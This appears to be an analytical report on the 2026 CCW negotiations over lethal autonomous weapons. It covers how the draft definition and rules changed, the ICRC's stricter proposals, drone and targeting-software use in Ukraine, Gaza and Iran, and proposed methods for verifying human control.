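Under the naval treaties, governments could count each other's ships but not weigh them. Goldman, a historian of these treaties whom Downs and colleagues cite, reports that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. If the same happens with autonomous weapons, states may obey the limits that outsiders can check and cheat on those that cover a weapon's internal workings.

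Well-designed inspection rules can sometimes ease the problem. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the forbidden type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Governments can also use outside inspectors, but only if they trust the inspectors to keep secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to trust them.

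Coe and Vaynman may trust governments' motives too much. A state that simply wants to keep a weapon can cite secrecy to refuse inspections, and outsiders often can't tell whether that is the real reason. The excuse would be credible for autonomous weapons, because inspectors examining the software that controls requests for human approval might also see the software that recognises targets.

Disagreement over how much inspection is enough can also prevent an agreement. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects a similar dispute over limits on training advanced AI models. Fear of spying would lead each government to restrict access, and opponents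 at home would cite the remaining doubt to demand more, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis would not necessarily help, because a program that finds violations in a rival's data can also find secrets there. Daley is writing about data centres, but inspecting drone software would raise the same difficulty.

### Would a ban bind only the law-abiding?

Thomas Callender, a defence researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, makes a common objection in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017). He calls a ban "symbolic at best" and argues that lawful nations would give up weapons that could protect their citizens, while rogue states and terrorists would build their own from technology already on sale, such as small quadcopters and phones that recognise faces. Poland made a similar argument about mines when it left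 the Ottawa Convention.

However, a ban that led lawful nations to give up useful weapons would be more than symbolic. Callender's real complaint is that it would constrain the wrong states. The CCW's rule on enemies that have not joined a protocol partly addresses this, but it would not protect members from a fellow member that cheated in secret.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it would also affect states that never join, and the evidence for this varies.

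A ban might stigmatize a weapon even among states that don't join it. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that this stigma matters much in battle, where they think fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies. Israel used white phosphorus again in 2023 after promising to phase out the shells, which fits their view.

Stigma may have more influence on what armies buy and what companies make. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had never joined the treaty against them. The company cited falling orders and difficulty getting political approval for foreign sales. The treaty was probably not the only cause, because American officials were also worried about Saudi bombing in Yemen. The United States still had enough old cluster shells to send large numbers to Ukraine from 2023.

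Members could refuse to export forbidden weapons or their parts. This would hurt a country that depends on foreign sensors or missiles, but it would do little about software that anyone can copy in seconds or a quadcopter that anyone can order. Callender's objection is strongest here, particularly for armed groups that need only a few dozen drones.

Given these replies, a ban would probably reduce the number and quality of forbidden weapons in some countries that don't join it. The replies give little reason to think it would stop a large military power with its own arms industry from building them.

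### From past wars to software

An autonomous weapon could belong at either end of Morrow's ranking, depending on who can change its settings. If only headquarters can, the weapon resembles poison gas, which soldiers can use only if their commanders let them. If any crew can switch off the need for approval, compliance depends on thousands of tired and frightened people, as it does with the rules on prisoners. This is another reason to build limits into the weapon, an option governments never had for protecting prisoners.

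Programming errors would add to the false alarms that weaken reciprocity. An army might also make thousands of remotely controlled drones autonomous with an overnight update, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a state can benefit from cheating, the more closely its rival has to watch it. The two also expect limits on cyber weapons to be harder to agree on than limits on warships, because outsiders cannot easily see cyber weapons or tell them from civilian technology.

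Morrow could also count only the violations that left evidence. He preferred histories written decades later, when historians had had time to separate real atrocities from rumours. A changed setting may leave no body, witness or document for a historian to find, and an enemy deciding whether to retaliate cannot wait decades. His results therefore apply best to rules on what an enemy can see, such as a ban on sending certain drones over towns, and much less to a rule that a person must approve the target in the last seconds before a strike.

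## The draft rules set against the systems militaries use

The rules in the text on autonomous weapons that governments agreed in September 2026 can be tested against weapons that armies already use. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted the text on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The text is not binding and lists elements that an instrument might contain. In November, the CCW's parties told the Group to "elaborate" an instrument, but they did not decide whether it would be binding or commit themselves to negotiating a treaty. The Group will probably start from these elements, so they are the best available guide to what a treaty might require.

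### How the definition changed

The Group rewrote its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system several times. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces the earliest of the versions in the table below, and a Congressional Research Service briefing (2025) quotes the one from November 2024. The final wording appears in the legal scholar Aurel Sari's article *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

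| Version | What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | A weapon system that, after activation, can select and engage a target without further intervention |
| November 2024 | An integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it |
| December 2025 | A functionally integrated combination that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks |
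| September 2026 | Weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life, without intervention by the person operating the system |

Sari explains how changing "functionally integrated" to "operating together" might make it less clear what counts as part of a weapon. The older wording left out a military weather station that sends wind data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording sets no such clear limit. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, a different machine may find the target in each attack, so the parts that make up "the weapon" can change. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

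The word "identify" seemed to exempt drones that receive their targets from separate software. The looser phrase probably closes that loophole, because the drone and the software can now count as one system if no person intervenes between them.

The reference to loss of life may open a different loophole. The owner of a small drone that only rams other drones could argue that the drone cannot kill anyone and so falls outside the definition. The chair said, however, that "is capable of" also covers the manner of engagement, so a weapon that could kill should count even when its crew uses it only against empty vehicles.

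### What the rules would require

The December 2025 rolling text, by the GGE on LAWS, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that an army cannot use lawfully for some other reason. It also called for human judgement and control over the rest, with specific limits on how they operate. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the draft of June 2026 with the final report and finds that many of the specific limits had gone. Together with statements by governments and the Red Cross, it gives this picture:

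| Rule in the December 2025 text | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Do not use a system if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Deleted |
| Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot be used lawfully | Deleted |
| Limit how many attacks a system can carry out by itself | Deleted |
| Stop a system from significantly changing its own mission without a person | Deleted |
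| Use the systems only against military objects | Deleted before the July 2026 draft |
| Review existing systems again after important modifications | Deleted |
| Review the legality of new systems | Kept, but tied to each state's own obligations |
| Investigate possible violations internally | Apparently shortened |

The deletions that 한겨레21 lists do not include the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, which was already law. They also do not include the requirement that a person can switch the weapon off in time or that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. This requirement would resemble the self-destruct rule for mines, but without a failure rate that a tester could measure.

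The rule on legal reviews seems to have become firmer in one respect. The December text said that states "should" conduct them. Stop Killer Robots' March statement, *Box IV* (2026), asked for the measures in that part of the text to become obligations, and the September text used "must" for legal reviews. But Türkiye then put on record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires reviews of new weapons, so on its reading the "must" adds no new obligation.

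The text keeps the CCW's usual approach to compliance. The December version provided for no inspectors or court, and each state would investigate its own forces. States could share their review practices voluntarily, as far as military and commercial secrecy allowed. They would have no duty to report to other parties, so an army that found a serious fault in its targeting software would not have to tell anyone outside the country. The amended mine protocol at least requires an annual report.

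### Objections in the final week

The chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on 3 September, the day before the Group finished. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

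Some critics had instead objected that the same paragraph let states keep forbidden systems for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception adapted from the cluster munitions treaty. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that one participant wanted the paragraph removed because it borrowed the exception without that treaty's reporting duties. The exception was later removed, along with the rule it qualified.

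Another dispute concerned the requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what terms such as "traceability" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, describing traceability, for example, as recording, keeping and being able to reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. All four terms were dropped. Traceability is probably the most serious loss, because without a log an army may be unable to find out why its drone hit a bus.

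The two main objectors to the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects gave conflicting reasons. The United States said the ban was redundant, since another paragraph already required lawful use. Israel said it went too far, because the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate the harm from an attack but does not require anyone to foresee the weapon's effects. If the ban was redundant, it would have placed no new limits on the United States, but on Israel's reading it was a new rule. Austria said the paragraph had been in the text for a long time without any delegation objecting.

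Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis for moving forward. The Group removed more from it over the next day and a half, but Switzerland still joined the consensus. Its government may have judged that a weak text was better than none, much as Ireland and Brazil did in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise said the report did not reflect all the progress but was enough to start negotiations.

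### The dispute over "human control"

Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", but the final draft requires "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" may apply only to "judgement", so supporters of the old wording worried that a machine could supply the control.

Pakistan explained the difference between judgement and control in 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on that judgement by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. An officer who can see that a drone is heading for an ambulance but cannot call it back has judgement without control.

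*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That standard would mostly test the operator's state of mind, so an operator who sincerely trusted a flawed system might meet it. In September, after the wording had changed, the American delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as critical advances.

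Governments can still read the final text differently. Italy said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye said that the text permits autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. On the loosest reading, an officer who approves a search area has controlled whatever a drone attacks there a day later.

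### The Red Cross's stronger rules

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, it calls for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turned part of this into treaty language. Its main addition would prohibit developing or using systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the set of features a weapon looks for, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the CCW's definition of a mine.

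The ICRC gives several reasons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. According to 한겨레21, software trained to spot soldiers with rifles might, for example, learn to look for people holding long objects, and then attack someone with an umbrella or a crutch.

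A second addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank remains a military object all day, whereas a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning may be full of commuters when a drone arrives in the afternoon.

This second rule would constrain armies considerably. Soldiers in Ukraine often travel on motorbikes and in civilian vans, which are military objectives only while soldiers are using them. A drone could not attack these vehicles without an operator's decision, even on a road miles from any civilians. The rule would therefore be more likely than the September text to change what armies do, but they would also find it much harder to accept.

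### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions. It said humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States wanted the Group to spend more time working out how existing rules apply.

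This view has some merit. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters does not depend on the technology, so it does not go out of date. An army that sends a drone it cannot control into a crowded market already breaks the law. A rule written for the drones of 2026 might also prevent a safer design in 2030.

Its weakness is that much of the existing law depends on what a commander could reasonably expect. If a drone that attacked only tanks in tests destroys an ambulance, the commander who sent it out may have broken no rule, and no person decided to attack the ambulance. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described a related argument from supporters of new rules, who see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

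A specific rule could avoid some of these difficulties. If a treaty barred drones from searching for targets for more than an hour, a strike after three hours would violate it whatever the commander had expected. But the limit would also forbid some harmless attacks, and it would not protect anyone the drone mistook for a target in its first ten minutes.

Governments can also disagree about what existing law requires, even if its text is sufficient. Israel and Austria argued over the ban on unpredictable effects and reached opposite conclusions, though both said they were describing existing law.

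### American and Chinese policy

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

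The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The Group's definition makes a similar exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also followed American policy closely.

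The American category depends on what a weapon is intended to do, while the Group's definition depends on what it can do. If a drone is meant to attack targets its pilot chooses but can also choose others itself, the Pentagon could call it semi-autonomous, but the Group's definition would seem to cover it. Sari (2026) examines the same two texts in more detail in *Target Selection by AWS*. The American terms are also in dispute, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them rather than starting again.

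The United States can change its directive on its own, so the directive is a weaker commitment than a treaty. Companies' agreements with the military can also depend on the directive. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then signed its own agreement. According to Varella, it reportedly bars the military from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This may rule out very little if the policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy.

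DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and aims to start operations by 1 October 2027. A single command could give headquarters more control over weapons' settings, which might improve compliance if Morrow's findings on poison gas also apply to autonomous weapons.

China's 2022 proposal to the Group would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by features such as being impossible to stop once launched and learning beyond what people expect. Few armies want a weapon they cannot stop, so most could accept such a ban without giving up anything they plan to use.

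### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Small attack drones often lose their radio link just before impact, because of jamming or because they drop behind a hill. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have therefore added cameras and small computers that keep a drone on its target after the link is lost. The pilot finds a vehicle and locks on to it, and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

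Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drone attacks that succeed from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Raising the success rate from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones needed for one hit from almost seven to fewer than one and a half. The figures probably come in part from people who build or fly the drones, and conditions vary widely along the front. Even if the true improvement were half as large, few commanders would want to give it up.

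Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a computer made by the American company Nvidia. Its analysts had wreckage to examine, which is good evidence of the hardware but would not necessarily show whether a Russian soldier had approved the target before the drone struck. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons with Western parts.

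It is also unclear how many drones people mean when they talk about autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that autonomous weapons are now being deployed there, while Reuters refers to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The two may well be describing some of the same drones. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers need to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous.

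Makers' claims about autonomy need particular care. In 2021, United Nations experts reported that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya in 2020, had been programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The maker, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but after the report its chief executive said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. A company has reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy when selling it and to play it down when facing legal questions. Five years after the report, there is no public proof of what the drones in Libya did.

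### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The best-known account of targeting software in Gaza is an April 2024 article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked if the rate held for the whole list.

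The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the software or its records. But in both accounts a person made the formal decision, which is the fact that matters most for the Group's definition.

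In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, a system by the company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps to find and prioritise targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That rate, about one every 86 seconds, does not show how carefully people checked the targets, because many teams could have worked at once. If fifty teams had shared the work equally, each could have spent about 72 minutes on every target it handled. The Pentagon has not published the numbers needed to judge how careful the checks were.

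An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

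These explanations call for different remedies. If an officer relied on an old file that wrongly listed the school as a military building, the same mistake could have happened in 1991 with paper maps. If the software ranked the building highly and a tired officer clicked "approve", better training or a slower process might have saved the children. If somebody warned that it was a school and nobody listened, the commanders were at fault. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

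### Four systems under the definition

The table applies the September 2026 definition to four kinds of system. The right-hand column shows what would happen if states added the ICRC's two proposals.

| System | Does the definition cover it? | What the agreed elements would change | What the ICRC's additions would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Yes, if it can hit crewed aircraft | Little | Little for missiles, but perhaps more for commercial drones |
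| Drone that locks on to a target chosen by a person | Probably not, unless it can also choose for itself | Nothing | Nothing |
| Drone that finds its own target | Yes | Legal review, testing and some limits on its mission | A ban if it hunts people, and a restriction to targets such as tanks and radars if it does not |
| Software that recommends targets | No, as long as a person decides on the attack | Nothing | Nothing |

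The American Phalanx, a ship's gun with its own radar, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could. Navies bought it to stop missiles, but in 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down a crewed American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that such older systems cause less concern because the user is nearby and can switch them off, and because they look for simple things such as projectiles in the sky. Navies already test these guns and train people to supervise them, so the agreed elements would mostly describe current practice.

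The ICRC's rule could cause problems for guns that protect bases from cheap quadcopters. A missile is military by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably a civilian object used for a military purpose. Negotiators could fix this with an exception for armed drones, although the gun would still need to distinguish them from journalists' drones.

Some drones can lock on to a target and follow it without the pilot. If the pilot picks out a particular lorry, such a drone seems to fall under the exception for targets that people have determined. But suppose the signal drops, the lorry drives behind a barn and a different lorry comes out. If the drone follows the second lorry, it has chosen a target that no person selected. The maker might call this a tracking error, but a drone that can acquire a new target without its pilot could count as autonomous under a test based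 on what it can do.

The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not apply here either, because it covers only weapons that meet the definition. A pilot could lock on to a single soldier, lose contact and let the drone finish the attack, even though the soldier might have surrendered in the meantime.

When most people talk about a treaty, they have in mind **a drone that finds its own target**, and the definition clearly covers it. An army would have to review the drone's legality, make sure that people can understand its likely effects, and keep it under a responsible command. The draft seems to have kept limits on its types of target, area and flying time, but it dropped the limit on the number of attacks. An army could still send the drone to look for infantry, which the ICRC's proposal would forbid. This is the only case in the table where the choice between the two texts decides whether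 a weapon is legal.

UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes AI that assists people, such as a vision system that draws a person's attention to objects but cannot act on them. The targeting systems Maven and Lavender are far more elaborate, but according to published accounts, a person still decides on each strike. The agreed elements and the ICRC's additions would therefore not have applied to the attack on the school in Minab. The general law of war did apply, including the duty to do everything feasible to check that a target is military.

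Sari's reading could bring some of this software back under the draft rules. If a program can pass a target directly to a weapon, it may be part of a combination that is "capable of" attacking without a person, even if officers normally approve every strike. A government that followed this reading might have to review the whole network as a weapon. Armies would probably resist, since almost any military computer can send data to another.

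### What would stay outside

The September text would not cover most military AI. Its definition of an autonomous weapon does not include software that watches borders, translates intercepted calls, plans supplies or ranks targets for a human officer, and it probably does not include many of the drones now flying in Ukraine. The CCW's rules are also written for armed conflict, so police could use a weapon that a protocol had forbidden to soldiers. There is no public inventory from which to estimate the share of military AI that the text would leave out.

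The most serious accusations about AI and civilian deaths concern Gaza and Iran, where software recommended targets and people approved them. There is much less evidence that a drone has killed civilians after selecting them entirely on its own. This could be because such attacks are still rare, because armies hide them, or because nobody can tell afterwards whether a person chose the target. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still be worth having to prevent future harm, as its supporters say, but it would not address the cases that have caused the most alarm so far.

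An army could also take a system out of the definition without changing much. Suppose a drone finds its own targets. To avoid a new treaty's rules, the army adds a radio link and a screen on which an operator approves each target, and the operator approves 500 in a row at two seconds each. The drone no longer meets the definition because a person intervenes in every attack, but the people under it are hardly any safer. Negotiators could try to prevent this by specifying how much an operator must know and how long the decision must take. The September text does not set a minimum for either.

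## Whether limits on autonomy can be verified

The September text on autonomous weapons gives nobody the right to inspect another country's drones. Inspections alone would not be enough, because the same drone can often attack with or without a person's approval, and the difference may be entirely in its software. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem. Parts of their proposals use technology that already works, but nobody seems to have tested a complete system on weapons.

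### Inspecting one drone

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every attack, and an inspector examines a small attack drone. She finds a camera, a radio, a computer and a mount for explosives. A permitted drone needs all of these, including the computer, which keeps it on the pilot's chosen target if the radio link fails. But the same camera and computer could also find a target without the pilot.

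Inspectors could confirm from a drone's hardware that it complies with limits on autonomy only if it had no computer able to recognise targets. A treaty could ban such computers, but armies would then lose the guidance that has made drones in Ukraine much more likely to hit their targets.

The inspector therefore asks to see the software. She finds an instruction to wait for the pilot's approval and confirms that it is switched on. She must also rule out a hidden override, such as a code that tells the drone to stop waiting. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it "virtually impossible" to prove that software contains no such option. She may also learn from the software which shapes the drone recognises and what camouflage fools it, which would help her own government hide its tanks.

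Suppose an inspector examines one drone on 1 June and reports that it waits for approval. On 2 June the army sends an update to 5,000 drones that removes this wait, and it can restore the old version before her next visit. Her report is still accurate, but it covers only one drone as it was on 1 June.

Scharre and Lamberth point out that an army can update software much faster than it can build missiles or nuclear enrichment plants. They suggest monitoring the software continuously or building the limit into the hardware. They think inspections would be a weak solution until one of these methods works, even if governments agreed to inspections.

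### Telling military from civilian technology

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because the two carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that experts can check such physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

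Civilian uses make verification harder. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but their military and space rockets used similar boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The two governments could tell them apart by satellite, so they could agree on limits without inspections.

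Civilian and military nuclear plants are harder to tell apart, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which makes inspections easier for the country to accept.

Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks in the late 1970s, the Soviets kept asking for limits on the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could expose other military secrets. Worsening relations between the two countries also hurt the talks, so technology was probably not the only reason they failed.

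Drones resemble the anti-satellite case. Farmers and film crews use quadcopters that can also carry grenades, and armies use drones for so many jobs that a visit to one factory or base could reveal a great deal. After establishing that a drone is military, an inspector would still have to find out whether it attacks by itself. It may therefore be easier to check what a weapon did than what it could do, although that check can begin only after the attack.

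### Sealed records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a check of this kind in 2013. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes a newer version:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station records what the screen showed, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The army keeps the recording.
2. A program turns the recording into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one bit of the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
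3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the order. A second glass box on the weapon receives the code and stores the time at which the weapon fired.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure link.
5. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, at random or because of a complaint, and asks for the recordings. If they produce the same hashes, nobody has altered them.

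If the operator gave the order at 14:03:10 and the drone fired at 14:03:12, the order could have caused the attack. If the drone fired at 14:03:08, it did not wait for the order.

Unlike a simple log, the recordings would show how long an operator spent on each target and what the operator could see. If a treaty set a minimum standard for approval, investigators could check whether the operator met it.

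A thief who stole the stored hash codes would get only gibberish, as Gubrud and Altmann say, but the number of codes and their times would show how often and when an army attacked. The recordings would reveal more, such as how well its cameras work. Altmann would delay access to the recordings until they no longer mattered to the fighting, probably not much longer than a year. But in a four-year war, crews may still be using the same methods after that delay.

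The most serious weakness is that a sealed record cannot show that the army recorded every attack. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its AI program sends to outsiders. Signatures and hashes can show that nobody changed the program's log, but not that the log includes every email. To check that, an auditor can compare the log with the records of the mail server, which every email has to pass through.

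Nothing on a battlefield logs every attack the way a mail server logs every message. An army could keep some drones off the register and leave them without a glass box. Investigators would then need wreckage, a witness or a video to learn that an attack had happened, and would still have to work out whose drone it was.

Many attack drones also destroy themselves when they hit. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both codes. This loses the independent record on the weapon, and it fails if the enemy jams the link. An honest army whose drones lost contact in the last few hundred metres would have gaps in its records much like those of an army that was cheating.

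Random checks work well against routine violations and badly against rare ones. Suppose an army records 10,000 drone attacks, and in ten of them nobody approved the target. If investigators examine 100 recordings, they have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one of the ten. They would need to examine about 400 to raise that chance to one in three, the level above which retaliation deterred cheating in the earlier invented example. If 1,000 of the attacks lacked approval, a sample of 100 recordings would almost certainly include at least one of them. These odds assume that the forbidden attacks are in the records.

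Complaints could direct investigators to the right attacks, but governments may be slow to make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection.

*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024), a design study, suggests a different kind of recorder: a tamper-proof box on the drone that would store every sensor reading and everything the drone did in response. The box would give investigators a fuller account than a hash, but an enemy who found it might be able to read its data too.

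### Limits on what inspectors can see

Governments could avoid having to inspect software by limiting drones' size, number or range. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those that a pilot controls. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because inspectors could recognise a missile more easily than they could check whether it had a nuclear warhead.

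An inspector could check compliance with such a rule by measuring and weighing the drones, which would reveal little about how they work. Altmann also wants governments to exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states did for tanks.

The simplest rule of this kind would ban every armed vehicle without a crew. Gubrud and Altmann thought in 2013 that inspectors could verify such a ban fairly easily, since these vehicles have no room for people. By 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann accepted that those countries would not give them up any time soon.

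A limit on visible features is easier to check than a limit on autonomy, but it requires armies to give up more. It is easier to evade with small drones than with missiles, because soldiers can tape explosives to a civilian quadcopter in minutes, and an ordinary warehouse can hold thousands of quadcopters. A range limit on large drones seems more practical, because a long-range drone needs big wings or a lot of fuel, and both are hard to hide or add quickly.

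Some rules could instead cover behaviour that the other side can observe. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a limit on how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships. A captain can see whether the warship keeps its distance without knowing its code, but someone watching a drone dive at a lorry cannot tell whether a person approved the attack.

### Chips and secret software

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the data centres where companies train and run large models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections can often take their place. Their argument is more convincing for data centres, which are large buildings full of expensive chips, than for thousands of drones that soldiers carry in backpacks.

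*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and either report what the chip was doing or stop it from breaking a rule. A processor like this in a drone might prove that the drone's software required a person in the loop. If the processor only reported, an army could switch off the reports when war began, though its enemy would at least notice. If the processor enforced the rule, the limit might still hold after an overnight software update.

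Factory checks could protect the chips to some extent. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if somebody sabotaged 1,000 chips and inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The drone is a bigger problem, because its owner could replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one in wartime. Other governments would have to confirm that this was impossible without learning too much about the rest of the drone. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), also calls this a difficult problem. Aarne and Petrie describe the whole military application as quite speculative.

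They also ask how to turn a treaty's words into a rule that a chip can check. A chip can easily check that a button has sent a signal before an attack, but it is hard to check that a person has properly considered the target.

Cryptography might let an army prove something about its software without showing the software to anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an experiment in which producing a proof for a single output from a language model took 803 seconds. A drone's vision software can be much smaller than a language model, and the army could produce the proof after the flight. But a proof that one program produced one output would not show that the drone carried no other program.

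### Captured drones and national intelligence

Captured weapons can be examined without help from the government under suspicion, whereas every method discussed so far needs some cooperation from it. Ukrainian analysts identified the American computer in Russia's V2U from wreckage. If a drone's memory survived, they could also cut its radio link on a test range and see whether it attacked a dummy tank. The test would provide strong evidence under the September definition, which depends on what a system can do, but it would not show whether a person had approved a particular attack a month earlier.

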